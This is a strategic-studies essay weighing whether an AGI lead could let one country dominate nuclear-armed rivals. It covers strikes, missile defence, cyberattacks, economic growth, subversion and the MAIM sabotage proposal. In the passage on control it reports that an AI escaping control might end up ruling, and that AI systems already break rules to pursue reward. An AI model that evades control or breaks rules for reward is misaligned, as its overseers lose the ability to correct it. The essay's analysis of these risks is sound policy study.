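Proponents of the economic route can reply that none of these cases resembles the future they expect. The United States is much richer than Russia, but the two have broadly similar kinds of weapons. The gap with North Korea is enormous, but China supports North Korea. No country in these cases has AGI, and none has ever been 100 times as rich as every nuclear-armed rival while also being decades ahead in technology. Evidence from sanctions and Cold War crises may not apply to a world where one is.

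Mateusz answers with the example of the people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who have Stone Age technology and have driven away nearly everyone who has tried to make contact. But India could take the island in a day, and leaves it alone because the islanders threaten nobody and outsiders might infect them. The example shows only that a powerful state may choose not to use its power.

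A nuclear deterrent doesn't depend on relative wealth. A submarine with 100 warheads can destroy the same number of cities whether its owner produces 20 per cent of world output or 1 per cent. A larger economic lead helps only if the leading country can use it to neutralise those warheads, better withstand their effects, or persuade its rival to give them up.

Great wealth might make the effects of a nuclear attack somewhat easier to bear. The leading country could build shelters for its whole population and spread its industry over a wide area. If its economy doubled every year, it could lose half its factories and rebuild them within a year. It couldn't replace the dead, but its government might take greater risks in a crisis if it expected most of its people to survive. In the model above, this would lower the leader's cost of war.

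The economic gap would also make persuasion much cheaper. A leading country with 100 times its rival's output could double the rival's income by giving away 1 per cent of its own, and could also offer cures for diseases the rival could not otherwise treat. No government has ever made such an offer to a nuclear-armed state. In 2022 South Korea offered North Korea food, power stations, ports and hospitals in exchange for steps towards disarmament. North Korea refused, but the offer was small compared with what a country leading in AGI could afford.

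A rival might accept the larger offer if its government could stay in power and trusted the leading country to keep paying after the weapons were gone.

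## Does the winner-takes-all conclusion need one route or several together?

None of the five routes looks reliable on its own. That may not matter if any one of them would be enough, because a country with five doubtful ways to dominate its rivals could still have a good chance that at least one works. It matters much more if several have to work together.

Supporters of the winner-takes-all conclusion tend to argue that only one of several claims needs to be true (a disjunctive argument), while critics tend to argue that all of them do (a conjunctive argument). This helps explain why people looking at the same submarines, sensors and missiles give such different odds.

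### Adding routes and counting steps

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner lists better sensors, tiny drones, mass-produced interceptors, superhuman hacking and weapons nobody has imagined yet as routes to a decisive advantage. A reader can doubt one of these routes and still accept another. In his essay on decisive strategic advantage, Pimpale lists methods that might be "independently sufficient", including drone swarms, biological weapons, social engineering, nanotechnology and "unknown unknowns", though he notes that an attacker would combine some of them.

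The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that "an enormous number of things" have to go right for a disarming strike to rule out retaliation. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people have to perform correctly, and replacing the people with machines adds more hardware and software that can fail.

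As an illustration, if five independent routes to dominance each have a 20 per cent chance of working and any one is enough, the chance of dominance is 67 per cent, because all five fail only 33 per cent of the time (0.8^5). If dominance instead requires five independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of working, the chance is only 33 per cent. The likelihood of dominance therefore depends on whether one success is enough or all are needed, as well as on how likely each is.

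The 67 per cent figure depends on the routes being independent. Suppose instead that they all require the leader to be far enough ahead, which has a 30 per cent chance of happening, and that each route then has a 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works falls to 0.3 × 0.67, or about 20 per cent.

| Assumption about the five routes | Overall chance of each route | Chance that at least one works |
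|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 67% |
| Share a condition with a 30% chance; each then has a 20% chance | 6% | 20% |
| Share a condition with a 30% chance; each then has a 67% chance | 20% | 30% |
| All succeed or fail together | 20% | 20% |

Part of the fall from 67 to 20 per cent occurs because each route becomes less likely. But even if each route keeps its overall chance of 20 per cent, a shared condition cuts the chance that at least one works from 67 to 30 per cent. Adding more routes cannot raise that chance above the chance that the condition holds.

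### Three of the routes are mostly one plan

The disarming strike, missile defence and cyberattack on nuclear command are unlikely to be independent routes. *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (Glaser and Fetter 2016) describes how the United States would try to limit the damage from a war with China. It would attack China's nuclear forces on land and at sea and the command systems that launch them, and use missile defences against the warheads China still managed to fire.

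The three parts multiply, as in the earlier formula for how many warheads land. American planners use a similar calculation for their own weapons, according to Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, which examines a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. Apart from a small correction for warheads that hit high ground on the way, the formula is:

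probability of arrival = chance of surviving until launch × weapon reliability × chance of penetrating defences

The planners' formula leaves out the likelihood that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out, which the planners estimate separately. Hayes concludes that the overall probability of delivering a weapon as ordered is unknown. In 2019 General John Hyten, who then led Strategic Command, praised the command system's reliability to Congress but admitted that he could not effectively explain it. An attacker would have to predict how a rival's network would perform under attack, with far less information than Hyten had about his own.

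To see how the parts combine, suppose a rival owns 400 warheads. A first strike destroys 95 per cent of them, which leaves 20. A cyberattack keeps the launch order from reaching half of those until the attacker can destroy them, which leaves 10. The attacker's missile defence can engage up to 30 warheads and stops 90 per cent of those it engages. On average, one lands:

400 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1

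None of the three parts would come close to bringing dominance alone. With only the strike, 20 warheads would land; with only the cyberattack, 200; and with only the missile defence, 373. So it would be a mistake to give each part a 20 per cent chance of bringing dominance and conclude that the attacker has a 49 per cent chance overall.

Critics can make the opposite mistake by requiring each part of the plan to be perfect. In the combined plan, the strike only has to destroy 95 per cent of the warheads, whereas a strike alone would have to destroy 99.75 per cent to get the same result.

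| What happens | Warheads that survive | Warheads launched | Average number that land |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts work as planned | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| The cyberattack fails | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Decoys defeat the missile defence | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| The strike destroys 80% instead of 95% | 80 | 40 | 13 |
| The rival has warning, so the strike destroys 60% and the cyberattack fails | 160 | 160 | 133 |

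Warning harms the plan most because it weakens all three parts at once. A rival with warning disperses its forces, switches to backup channels, and then launches more missiles than the defence can engage.

Even if everything works as planned, the attacker can't count on escaping retaliation. If each of the 400 warheads lands or fails independently of the others, the chance that none lands is about 37 per cent. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) modelled China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found that it was "far from assured". Wu infers that China has a very low standard for what counts as an effective deterrent. Neither country attacked China, though both had other reasons not to. If a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter, the attacker has to bring the expected number of warheads that land very close to zero.

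The economic route and technological lock-in mostly provide money and time for the same military plan. The main exception is a voluntary deal. If the rival accepted a large enough offer, the leader wouldn't have to defeat any warheads, so the deal adds a separate chance of success.

Critics who argue that a decisive advantage requires several routes together should not assume the same of every danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes several ways AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, including fast autonomous attacks on command systems and better intelligence about where weapons are. Any one of these could make nuclear war more likely, as could the mistaken belief that a rival had such a capability. A country would need much more than one of these capabilities to dominate its rivals.

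### Conditions that all the routes share

Besides a technology that works, the country in front needs a large enough lead, AI it can control, leaders willing to use the advantage, and rivals that don't stop the project first.

The lead may be hard to get. According to Pimpale, many people writing about superintelligence in the early 2010s imagined programs that could go from human level to far beyond it in hours or weeks. Today's AI needs long training, so he expects the same change to take months or years. Several projects could then improve quickly at the same time, with none far ahead.

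The leader might try to hold rivals back by hacking them. Mateusz doubts this would be easy, because Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, took years to prepare. Much of the work was gathering intelligence and arranging access, which he considers harder to automate than writing code. China also has more technical staff than Iran, and they are better educated. He wrote this before AI's hacking ability grew quickly in 2026. That growth weakens his argument that the attack would be difficult, but it doesn't make spying on China easier.

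Control matters because a country can't dominate others with an AI that pursues its own aims. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a superintelligence that escaped control might end up ruling. They cite the July break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already break rules in pursuit of reward. They also report that 40 per cent of the AI researchers in a 2023 survey thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043. Mateusz adds that an AI might be able to wreck civilisation without being able to change the world order reliably in one country's favour. Evidence that AI is dangerous therefore doesn't always show that a government could use it to win.

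The leader also has to be willing to act. Pimpale quotes President Eisenhower rejecting a preventive nuclear war in the 1950s: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Mateusz points out that the United States chose not to attack North Korea in the early 2000s. He asks whether advocates of racing are relying on China not to call their bluff. These precedents suggest a method with few casualties would be much more useful than one that killed millions.

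Finally, rivals have to let the project finish. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why they might. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop the work, and bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start a nuclear war. Karl Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon, suggests that China might be content to follow close behind the United States and copy what works. But Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk an attack if it saw that its rival's AI was in an intelligence explosion. They compare this to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war.

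The overall chance of success depends heavily on these conditions. Suppose the routes would give a 67 per cent chance of success if all four conditions held. If each condition independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding, the overall chance is about 44 per cent. If each has a 70 per cent chance, it is about 16 per cent.

### What a list of routes can prove

A list of possible routes supports the theoretical thesis, one of Mateusz's four. That thesis leaves open how hard the technology would be to build and who would build it first.

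The practical thesis, that the United States can get a decisive advantage soon enough, also depends on a large enough lead, control of the AI and willingness to act. A long list of inventions does little to show that these conditions will hold. In a footnote, Mateusz complains that people often move from "we know very little, so more may be possible than we think" to "everything we want is achievable".

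The case for racing to dominate needs all four theses, but the winner-takes-all conclusion doesn't need the two claiming that American dominance would be good and that racing would be wise.

Mateusz also considers what happens if the practical thesis is false and nobody realises it. The United States might win the race but gain only a smaller advantage, or both countries might build more dangerous weapons and end up in a stand-off like the Cold War.

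### Assumptions that also imply danger

Some of the shared conditions work against each other, though people often treat them as separate hurdles. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) develops this point by accepting two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. It argues that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

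According to one argument, superintelligence would be decisive only if it arrived in a very rapid leap and could defeat existing nuclear deterrents. If progress were gradual, rivals could build their own systems or intervene in time. But a rapid leap would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the AI, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on much stronger ones. Losing control would be catastrophic, because the AI is assumed to be capable of defeating a superpower's armed forces.

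The prospect of a decisive advantage also gives rivals a reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see three ways a country could race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do. But then they aren't racing, which removes the main reason to race against them.
- It keeps its progress secret, which they consider unlikely because of the data centres, energy and people involved.
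- Its rivals think they have a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

Spying creates a related dilemma. If rivals can steal the research, they keep up and the lead disappears, but if they can't, they have more reason to use force.

Even if a country avoided both war and loss of control, the few people in charge of its AI could use it to seize power at home. Their doing so would defeat the aim of protecting democracy, though the country could still dominate others.

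An illustrative example shows how these tensions change the odds. Suppose a fast intelligence explosion and gradual progress are equally likely.

| | Fast | Gradual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead is large enough | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Leader controls its AI | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| Rivals don't stop the project | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| All three | 18% | 8% | 13% |

Multiplying the averages for the three conditions gives 23 per cent. The correct answer is 13 per cent, because the fast scenario provides the lead but makes control and peace less likely, while the gradual scenario does the reverse.

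Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely loss of control is, and a leader might still get past all three dangers. Their argument is strongest against people who are confident of an overwhelming advantage but dismiss the risk of war or losing control. Goldstein and Salib reach a similar conclusion. They argue that the winner of the race won't rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that everyone is in danger, whoever wins, if AGI threatens it.

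#### Models of the race

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if it believed the other would too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is more than one in nine. This result depends on the low payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 12 instead of 2, each state would do better by racing, regardless of what the other did.

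*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which the size of the winner's advantage, the capability gap and the risk of catastrophe can all vary. The model has four kinds of outcome. In one, states race even though they expect ruin, because they fear a rival's victory more. In another, they would prefer a joint pause but are afraid to pause alone.

Other models assume the winner-takes-all conclusion from the start. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AGI race with a nuclear stand-off. Ignoring a fixed cost, its formula for how valuable a prize must be to justify a nuclear first strike is:

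minimum prize = damage from retaliation × chance the strike fails ÷ chance it succeeds

If retaliation would do 100 units of damage, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least about 11 units, and one with a 10 per cent chance only if it is worth at least 900. The model leaves this restraint out of the AGI race because it assumes that the first country to get AGI dominates completely and that nobody can retaliate. It can describe how states would behave under those assumptions, but it is not evidence for them.

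### When counting steps misleads

A critic can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50 per cent chance at each, which comes to about 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75 per cent chance of the nomination, and he won it.

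The mistake was to multiply the wrong numbers. The right number for each stage is the chance of passing it given that all the earlier stages went well, and a candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed. Similarly, an AI that had managed to locate every submarine would be much more capable than today's systems, so it would probably be good at guiding missiles too.

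Suppose a plan has five technical steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is about 3 per cent. Now suppose each step's success depends on whether AI becomes superintelligent, which has a 50 per cent chance. Each step has a 95 per cent chance of success if it does and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't. Each step still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed rises to about 39 per cent.

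Routes that depend on a shared cause tend to succeed or fail together. This makes it less likely that at least one of them works, so supporters can't count the military routes as separate chances. But when the steps of a single plan share a cause, it is more likely that they all succeed, so critics can't treat every technical step as independent.

Better AI may help an attacker by improving sensors, missiles and hacking together, but it doesn't make a president more willing to start a nuclear war, and it may make a rival more likely to attack first.

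Arbital identifies two more errors. People forget that a step may be avoidable. For example, an attacker that could permanently block every launch order wouldn't need to find the submarines. People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, which can greatly change the result. Ten steps at 80 per cent each give an 11 per cent chance of success, but at 98 per cent each they give 82 per cent.

Supporters can make the reverse error by slightly overestimating the chance of each route on a long list. If ten independent routes each have a 5 per cent chance of working, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one works. Raising each route's chance to 10 per cent raises the total to 65 per cent. Nobody can reliably tell a 5 per cent chance from a 10 per cent chance for a weapon that doesn't exist.

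### Technologies nobody has thought of

Supporters can also reply that any list of routes is incomplete, because a superintelligence would invent things people can't foresee. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. For example, if a state could protect its launch network by disconnecting it from the internet, supporters can reply that the AI would learn to brainwash the officers who run it. Fearon has no answer to an AI that can do that, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would even be among the world's top five problems by then. He also argues that racing to get such powers would make little sense, because people couldn't safely trust even their own government with them.

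Fearon also doubts that trying to define superintelligence is useful, since by hypothesis people can't conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues object that something hard to conceive of isn't necessarily improbable, citing viruses before modern medicine. They are right that ignorance is no reason to put the chance at zero, but an estimate of 20 per cent needs some other basis.

Pimpale expects unknown inventions to matter less at first. He thinks early superintelligence would develop technologies people already foresee before it reached stranger ones, and that a state would use the first method that worked, in case a rival caught up. He notes that H. G. Wells imagined atomic weapons in 1914, about 30 years before anyone built them. But one successful prediction is weak evidence, because people forget the inventions nobody predicted.

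Adding routes also raises the overall chance by less when the routes share a condition. In the earlier example, a sixth independent route with a 20 per cent chance raises the overall chance from 67 to 74 per cent. If all the routes also depend on a condition that has a 30 per cent chance of being met, the sixth raises it only from 20 to 22 per cent, and no number of further routes can raise it above 30 per cent.

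An unknown technology would help the leading country more if it removed one of the conditions the routes share. A weapon that needed no factories might work with a lead of only weeks. A harmless way to deactivate nuclear weapons from a distance, one of Aschenbrenner's examples, would make political leaders much more willing to act. This argument is better than just adding unknown technologies to the list of routes, but it requires an invention with very specific properties.

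New ideas would help defenders too. Fearon relays a suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake. He also suggests that a state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's territory, as traffickers smuggle drugs. If a defender has five independent methods of retaliation and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of defeating each, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one works.

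## Which routes still work if rivals can always retaliate with nuclear weapons?

Suppose AI never gives any country a reliable way to destroy, intercept or block a rival's whole nuclear force. The United States, Russia and China can each absorb an attack and still destroy many of the attacker's cities, and all three governments know it. The table shows what each route could still give the country that leads in AGI.

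| Route | Monopoly | Veto | Hegemony | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarming strike | No: enough weapons survive to retaliate | Only on lesser matters: a partial strike reduces the damage but can't prevent it | No: threatening to attack wins few willing followers | Slight: it could limit damage in a war, but fear of it might make the rival fire early |
| Missile defence | No: enough warheads get through | Only on lesser matters: the leader can run somewhat greater risks | Some: the leader can offer allies protection from small attacks | Some: it can stop an accidental launch or a small attack |
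| Cyberattack on nuclear command | No: the launch order gets through eventually | No: the rival repairs the flaw once the leader reveals it | No: secret access to a network attracts no followers | Slight: the same skills help the leader repair its own networks |
| Economic outgrowth | No: the rival keeps its weapons and its own AI | Only on lesser matters: wealth can't buy obedience on vital ones | Yes, over most states: they need the leader's markets and goods | Yes: the leader can easily afford forces that would survive an attack |
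| Technological lock-in | Perhaps on the best AI, but not on force | Only if the rival tolerates being blocked | Yes, over most states: they depend on the leader's AI | Some: defences improve, but a frightened rival may attack the project |

The three military routes cannot give one country dominance if rivals can always retaliate with nuclear weapons, because they depend on removing that ability. They could still help the leading country in disputes that depend on which side will accept more risk of nuclear war. Fearon, in the Perry World House volume, compares these disputes to auctions.

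Missile defence makes the leader willing to accept more risk in a dispute. In the earlier model of such disputes, it raised the leader's limit from 5 to 20 per cent. The rival would still win a dispute over its AGI programme, for which it would accept a 50 per cent risk. But the leader would now win a dispute over an island for which the rival would accept only a 10 per cent risk.

Economic outgrowth and technological lock-in still mostly work. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and most of the rest would find it hard to refuse the leader's medicines, machines and AI systems. This could give the leader hegemony over most of the world, though not over Russia or China.

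### Wars in other countries

Goldstein and Salib expect a country that leads in AGI to gain most in proxy wars, where nuclear-armed states support opposing sides in someone else's country. American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion didn't threaten the United States' existence. Proxy wars stay conventional, and a country with AGI could equip its side far better.

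If China won the race, the United States could still credibly threaten nuclear retaliation against an invasion of its own territory, but probably not against Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Goldstein and Salib describe the consequence of coming second as "losing the power to police the globe". They think the winning country might start many more wars of expansion without greatly increasing the risk of all-out nuclear war, as long as it didn't invade other nuclear-armed states.

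The leader's advantage might be smaller than it expects if its rival can supply the other side in a war with AI weapons that are only slightly worse. Fearon thinks that once several states have AGI, it will probably favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them and more accurate weapons can hit them. He also expects cyberattacks to make every army less sure that its own systems will work, which could discourage complicated offensives.

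### Ways around nuclear weapons

The leader might also try to control a nuclear-armed rival by methods that the rival couldn't plausibly answer with a nuclear strike. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI might well produce new forms of competition that avoid nuclear weapons. But he said sanctions, information operations and cyberattacks have an "extremely mixed" record of coercing nuclear-armed states, and that even that description was generous.

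#### Persuasion

An AI could hold millions of private conversations in a rival's language, each tailored to the person. A threat by the rival to answer such propaganda with nuclear weapons is hard to believe, because propaganda kills nobody and there is no clear moment at which to respond.

Russia's campaign to influence the 2016 American election shows that nuclear weapons don't deter this kind of interference. The United States responded with sanctions and expelled 35 Russian diplomats. But the campaign may not have achieved much. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied American Twitter users and found no meaningful link between seeing posts from Russia's best-known influence operation and changes in attitudes or voting.

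Chatbots are more persuasive than those posts were. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues asked people to discuss an election with an AI that supported one of the candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about ten points.

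Effects of that size could decide a close election, but that is far from controlling a government. China's leaders don't face competitive national elections, and they can block foreign chatbots. Fearon considers it fanciful that an AI could make most of a population believe whatever its owner wanted. He thinks AI propaganda is more likely to make people distrust everyone and disagree more. That would weaken a rival without making it obey.

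#### Covert subversion

Subversion goes beyond persuasion to bribery, blackmail and secret support for a coup. The victim may not know who is responsible, or may find out only after a new government controls its nuclear forces. A threat to retaliate does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden.

In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted more than 60 secret American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War. About 40 per cent brought a US-backed government to power, mostly in countries much weaker than the Soviet Union. From 1949 the CIA parachuted agents into Soviet Ukraine to work with nationalist rebels, and Soviet security forces caught or killed nearly all of them. The Soviet Union didn't go to war over these missions, so ordinary police work did more to protect it from them than its nuclear weapons did.

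AI could help an attacker find officials to bribe and write convincing false messages, but it could also help the rival's security services watch those officials. Even a successful operation might not produce an obedient government. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in four countries, and Western governments spent years worrying about who controlled them.

#### Threats to leaders

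Aschenbrenner suggests that a country with superintelligence could use small drones to threaten to kill every leader who opposes it. A president threatened in private might give in rather than start a war that would kill millions of people. A president who had been killed couldn't order retaliation, and Goldstein and Salib note that killing the American president could leave the country less able to launch its weapons until it was clear who had taken over.

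There is little evidence that assassinating a leader gives the attacker control over the country. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, in *Hit or Miss?* (2009), examined 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Killing an autocrat made a move to democracy more likely, while killing a democratic leader had little effect on the country's institutions, but the killer didn't get to choose what the successor did in either case.

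To control a government this way, the leading country would have to keep its threat working against every successor. The rival could hide its leaders or authorize commanders to retaliate if those leaders died. North Korea announced an automatic nuclear response in 2022, which already makes attacking its leadership riskier.

#### Gains too gradual to justify retaliation

Amodei suggests that a state might take over another so slowly that a nuclear response never seems appropriate. The earlier formula for acceptable risk gives this some support. Suppose a rival would lose 100 units in a nuclear war and 2 units from each of 20 small steps the leader takes. The rival would accept only a 2 per cent risk of war to stop any one step, but a 40 per cent risk to stop all 20 at once.

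States do get away with small gains. China began building artificial islands in the South China Sea in 2013, and by 2016 it had runways on several of them. The United States objected but didn't use force. Even attacks on a nuclear-armed state's own territory haven't always led to nuclear retaliation. In August 2024 Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months. In June 2025 it smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to destroy bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia answered both attacks with conventional weapons.

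These cases show that a nuclear-armed state may tolerate more than its threats imply, but not that anyone can gradually take control of one. Ukraine gained no influence over the Russian government, and Russia eventually recovered nearly all the land. The rival can also take small steps of its own, such as expelling foreign companies. As its position worsens, its leaders may start to judge each new step against it by where the series is heading.

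### How a weaker country could interrupt the leader

A country that is behind in AI might attack the leader's AI project instead of waiting. The attacker's nuclear weapons would make it dangerous for the leader to respond with an invasion. Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon, writes that possible targets include data centres, chip factories, power supplies and researchers, and that methods range from hacking and sabotage to assassination and missile strikes.

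Some of these attacks would be hard to deter. The leader may be unable to prove who sabotaged it, though Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide usually do less damage. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not work either, since a country losing the race might accept losing its own AI industry if it could cripple a better one.

If secure nuclear forces persist, the routes that could bring sudden dominance fail. The remaining routes are slow, so they depend on the rival holding back for years. In the earlier example of 30 per cent growth, the leader needed about 5 years to produce half of world output and 14 to produce 90 per cent. If a rival had a 20 per cent chance each year of seriously disrupting the leader's AI industry, the leader would have a 33 per cent chance of avoiding disruption for 5 years and a 4 per cent chance of avoiding it for 14.

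But the rival would have reasons to hold back. The leader also has nuclear weapons and might use them after a large enough attack. A rival whose deterrent is safe can also survive being outgrown, so it has less reason to risk a war than one that expects to lose everything.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang build a whole strategy on this ability to interrupt, the stand-off they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The argument has four steps, according to Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*:

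1. The first country with superintelligence could dominate the world.
2. China would rather risk a war than let the United States do this.
3. The United States would rather limit its AI development than fight China.
4. Both countries therefore limit their most dangerous projects, and neither attacks.

The same reasoning would apply with the countries reversed. The threatened attacks escalate in stages, and each stage gives the other side a chance to stop. A state might begin by spying on a project and secretly sabotaging its training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

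*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers several critics of the plan. It argues that AI projects are easy to attack because they need billions of dollars' worth of chips in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. It adds that security at most laboratories is lax and that states could block chip supplies for months or years. Its main example of a project that would justify sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AIs design their successors without human help.

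Despite its name, MAIM is a threat to stop a project before it succeeds, unlike mutual assured destruction, which threatens punishment after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could agree on inspections.

The argument from domination would also be much weaker if every government were sure that its nuclear deterrent would survive. Governments would still have a reason to sabotage a project they thought might escape human control, because losing control of it would endanger them even if their deterrents survived.

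#### Would anyone know when to attack?

A state must detect a dangerous project before it can stop it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan's supporters admit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that AI takes over research gradually, so a developer could keep making small advances without clearly crossing a line. It also argues that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

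For example, Google made differing statements in late 2026 about how much AI was speeding up its research, and a foreign intelligence agency would have had to decide which to believe.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a warning can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how bad it would have to be, and nobody has tested them by taking down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. This argument is weaker if the recursion takes only weeks, or if most of it happens before outsiders recognise it.

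#### Delay or prevention?

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model, and they can limit an attack on their machines by switching off the power. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other, but MIRI's writer had not yet seen this stop AI development.

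The weaker country might need only a delay. If the United States leads by seven months and sabotage delays it by seven months, it loses its lead, provided China's own project continues. But the United States would probably retaliate against that project, which would slow both countries and might preserve the gap. Hendrycks and Khoja say the plan would be useful even if it only persuaded a determined state to choose less risky methods.

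#### Could the leader deter the sabotage?

Wildeford and Delaney's strongest objection is that the leader could use nuclear deterrence to protect its data centres. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China would have to weigh that risk before attacking. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes, a dangerously unstable situation.

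An open attack would also have to be very large. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues at RAND had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for signs that the critical moment had come. Mazarr adds that mutual assured destruction kept the Cold War from becoming a nuclear war because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to attack first.

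Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence causes this tension and that their plan would reduce it through communication and inspections. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly argues that stability would require each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects, but that governments could deliberately increase both abilities.

China's government would also have to believe that it was in danger. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that shared those doubts might see no reason to sabotage an American project until it was too late.

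Some RAND researchers would rather make attacks on AI projects useless. Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's projects, spread out and protect their own, and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours protecting the AI industry and preparing countermeasures to new weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. Both proposals assume that a country can stay safe even if its rival gets there first.

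### Does AGI make deterrence irrelevant?

Others think that nuclear deterrence is the wrong model for AGI. *The Nuclear Fallacy*, a January 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the first country to deploy AGI gains supremacy and the loser gives up its sovereignty, so both governments race even if they know the technology is unsafe. The article says they are in a "suicide region", where each fears the other side winning more than it fears catastrophe.

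*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains a mathematical version of this argument. A disaster caused by AI harms everyone, whichever country deployed it, so its cost cancels out when a country compares winning with losing. For example, suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, a disaster costs each country 1,000, and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent whoever goes first:

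value of deploying first = 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10

value of letting the rival deploy first = 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −100

Each country does better by deploying first, even though it expects the result to be worse than if nobody deployed. Making a disaster twice as bad would lower both values by 100 and leave the choice unchanged.

The advantage of deploying first depends on what the loser keeps. If a secure nuclear deterrent protects the loser's territory and government, coming second might be worth 80 instead of nothing. The value of letting the rival go first then rises to −28 (0.9 × 80 − 100), and the advantage of deploying first falls from 90 to 18.

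That smaller advantage can change the decision if rushing makes a disaster more likely. If cutting corners on safety to go first raised the chance of disaster from 10 to 12 per cent, going first would be worth −32. A country that expected to lose everything would still rush, because −32 is better than −100, but one that trusted its deterrent would not, because −28 is better than −32. The paper proposes that countries agree to share the winnings so that they have less reason to rush. A secure deterrent has a similar effect without an agreement, because it guarantees that the loser keeps something.

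*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, raises a different objection, that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas people who fear AI think that building AGI is the same as using it. That would be true of an AI that escaped control as soon as it was switched on, but then no country would have won. If the builders kept control, they would still have to decide whether to use AGI against a rival that could destroy their cities.
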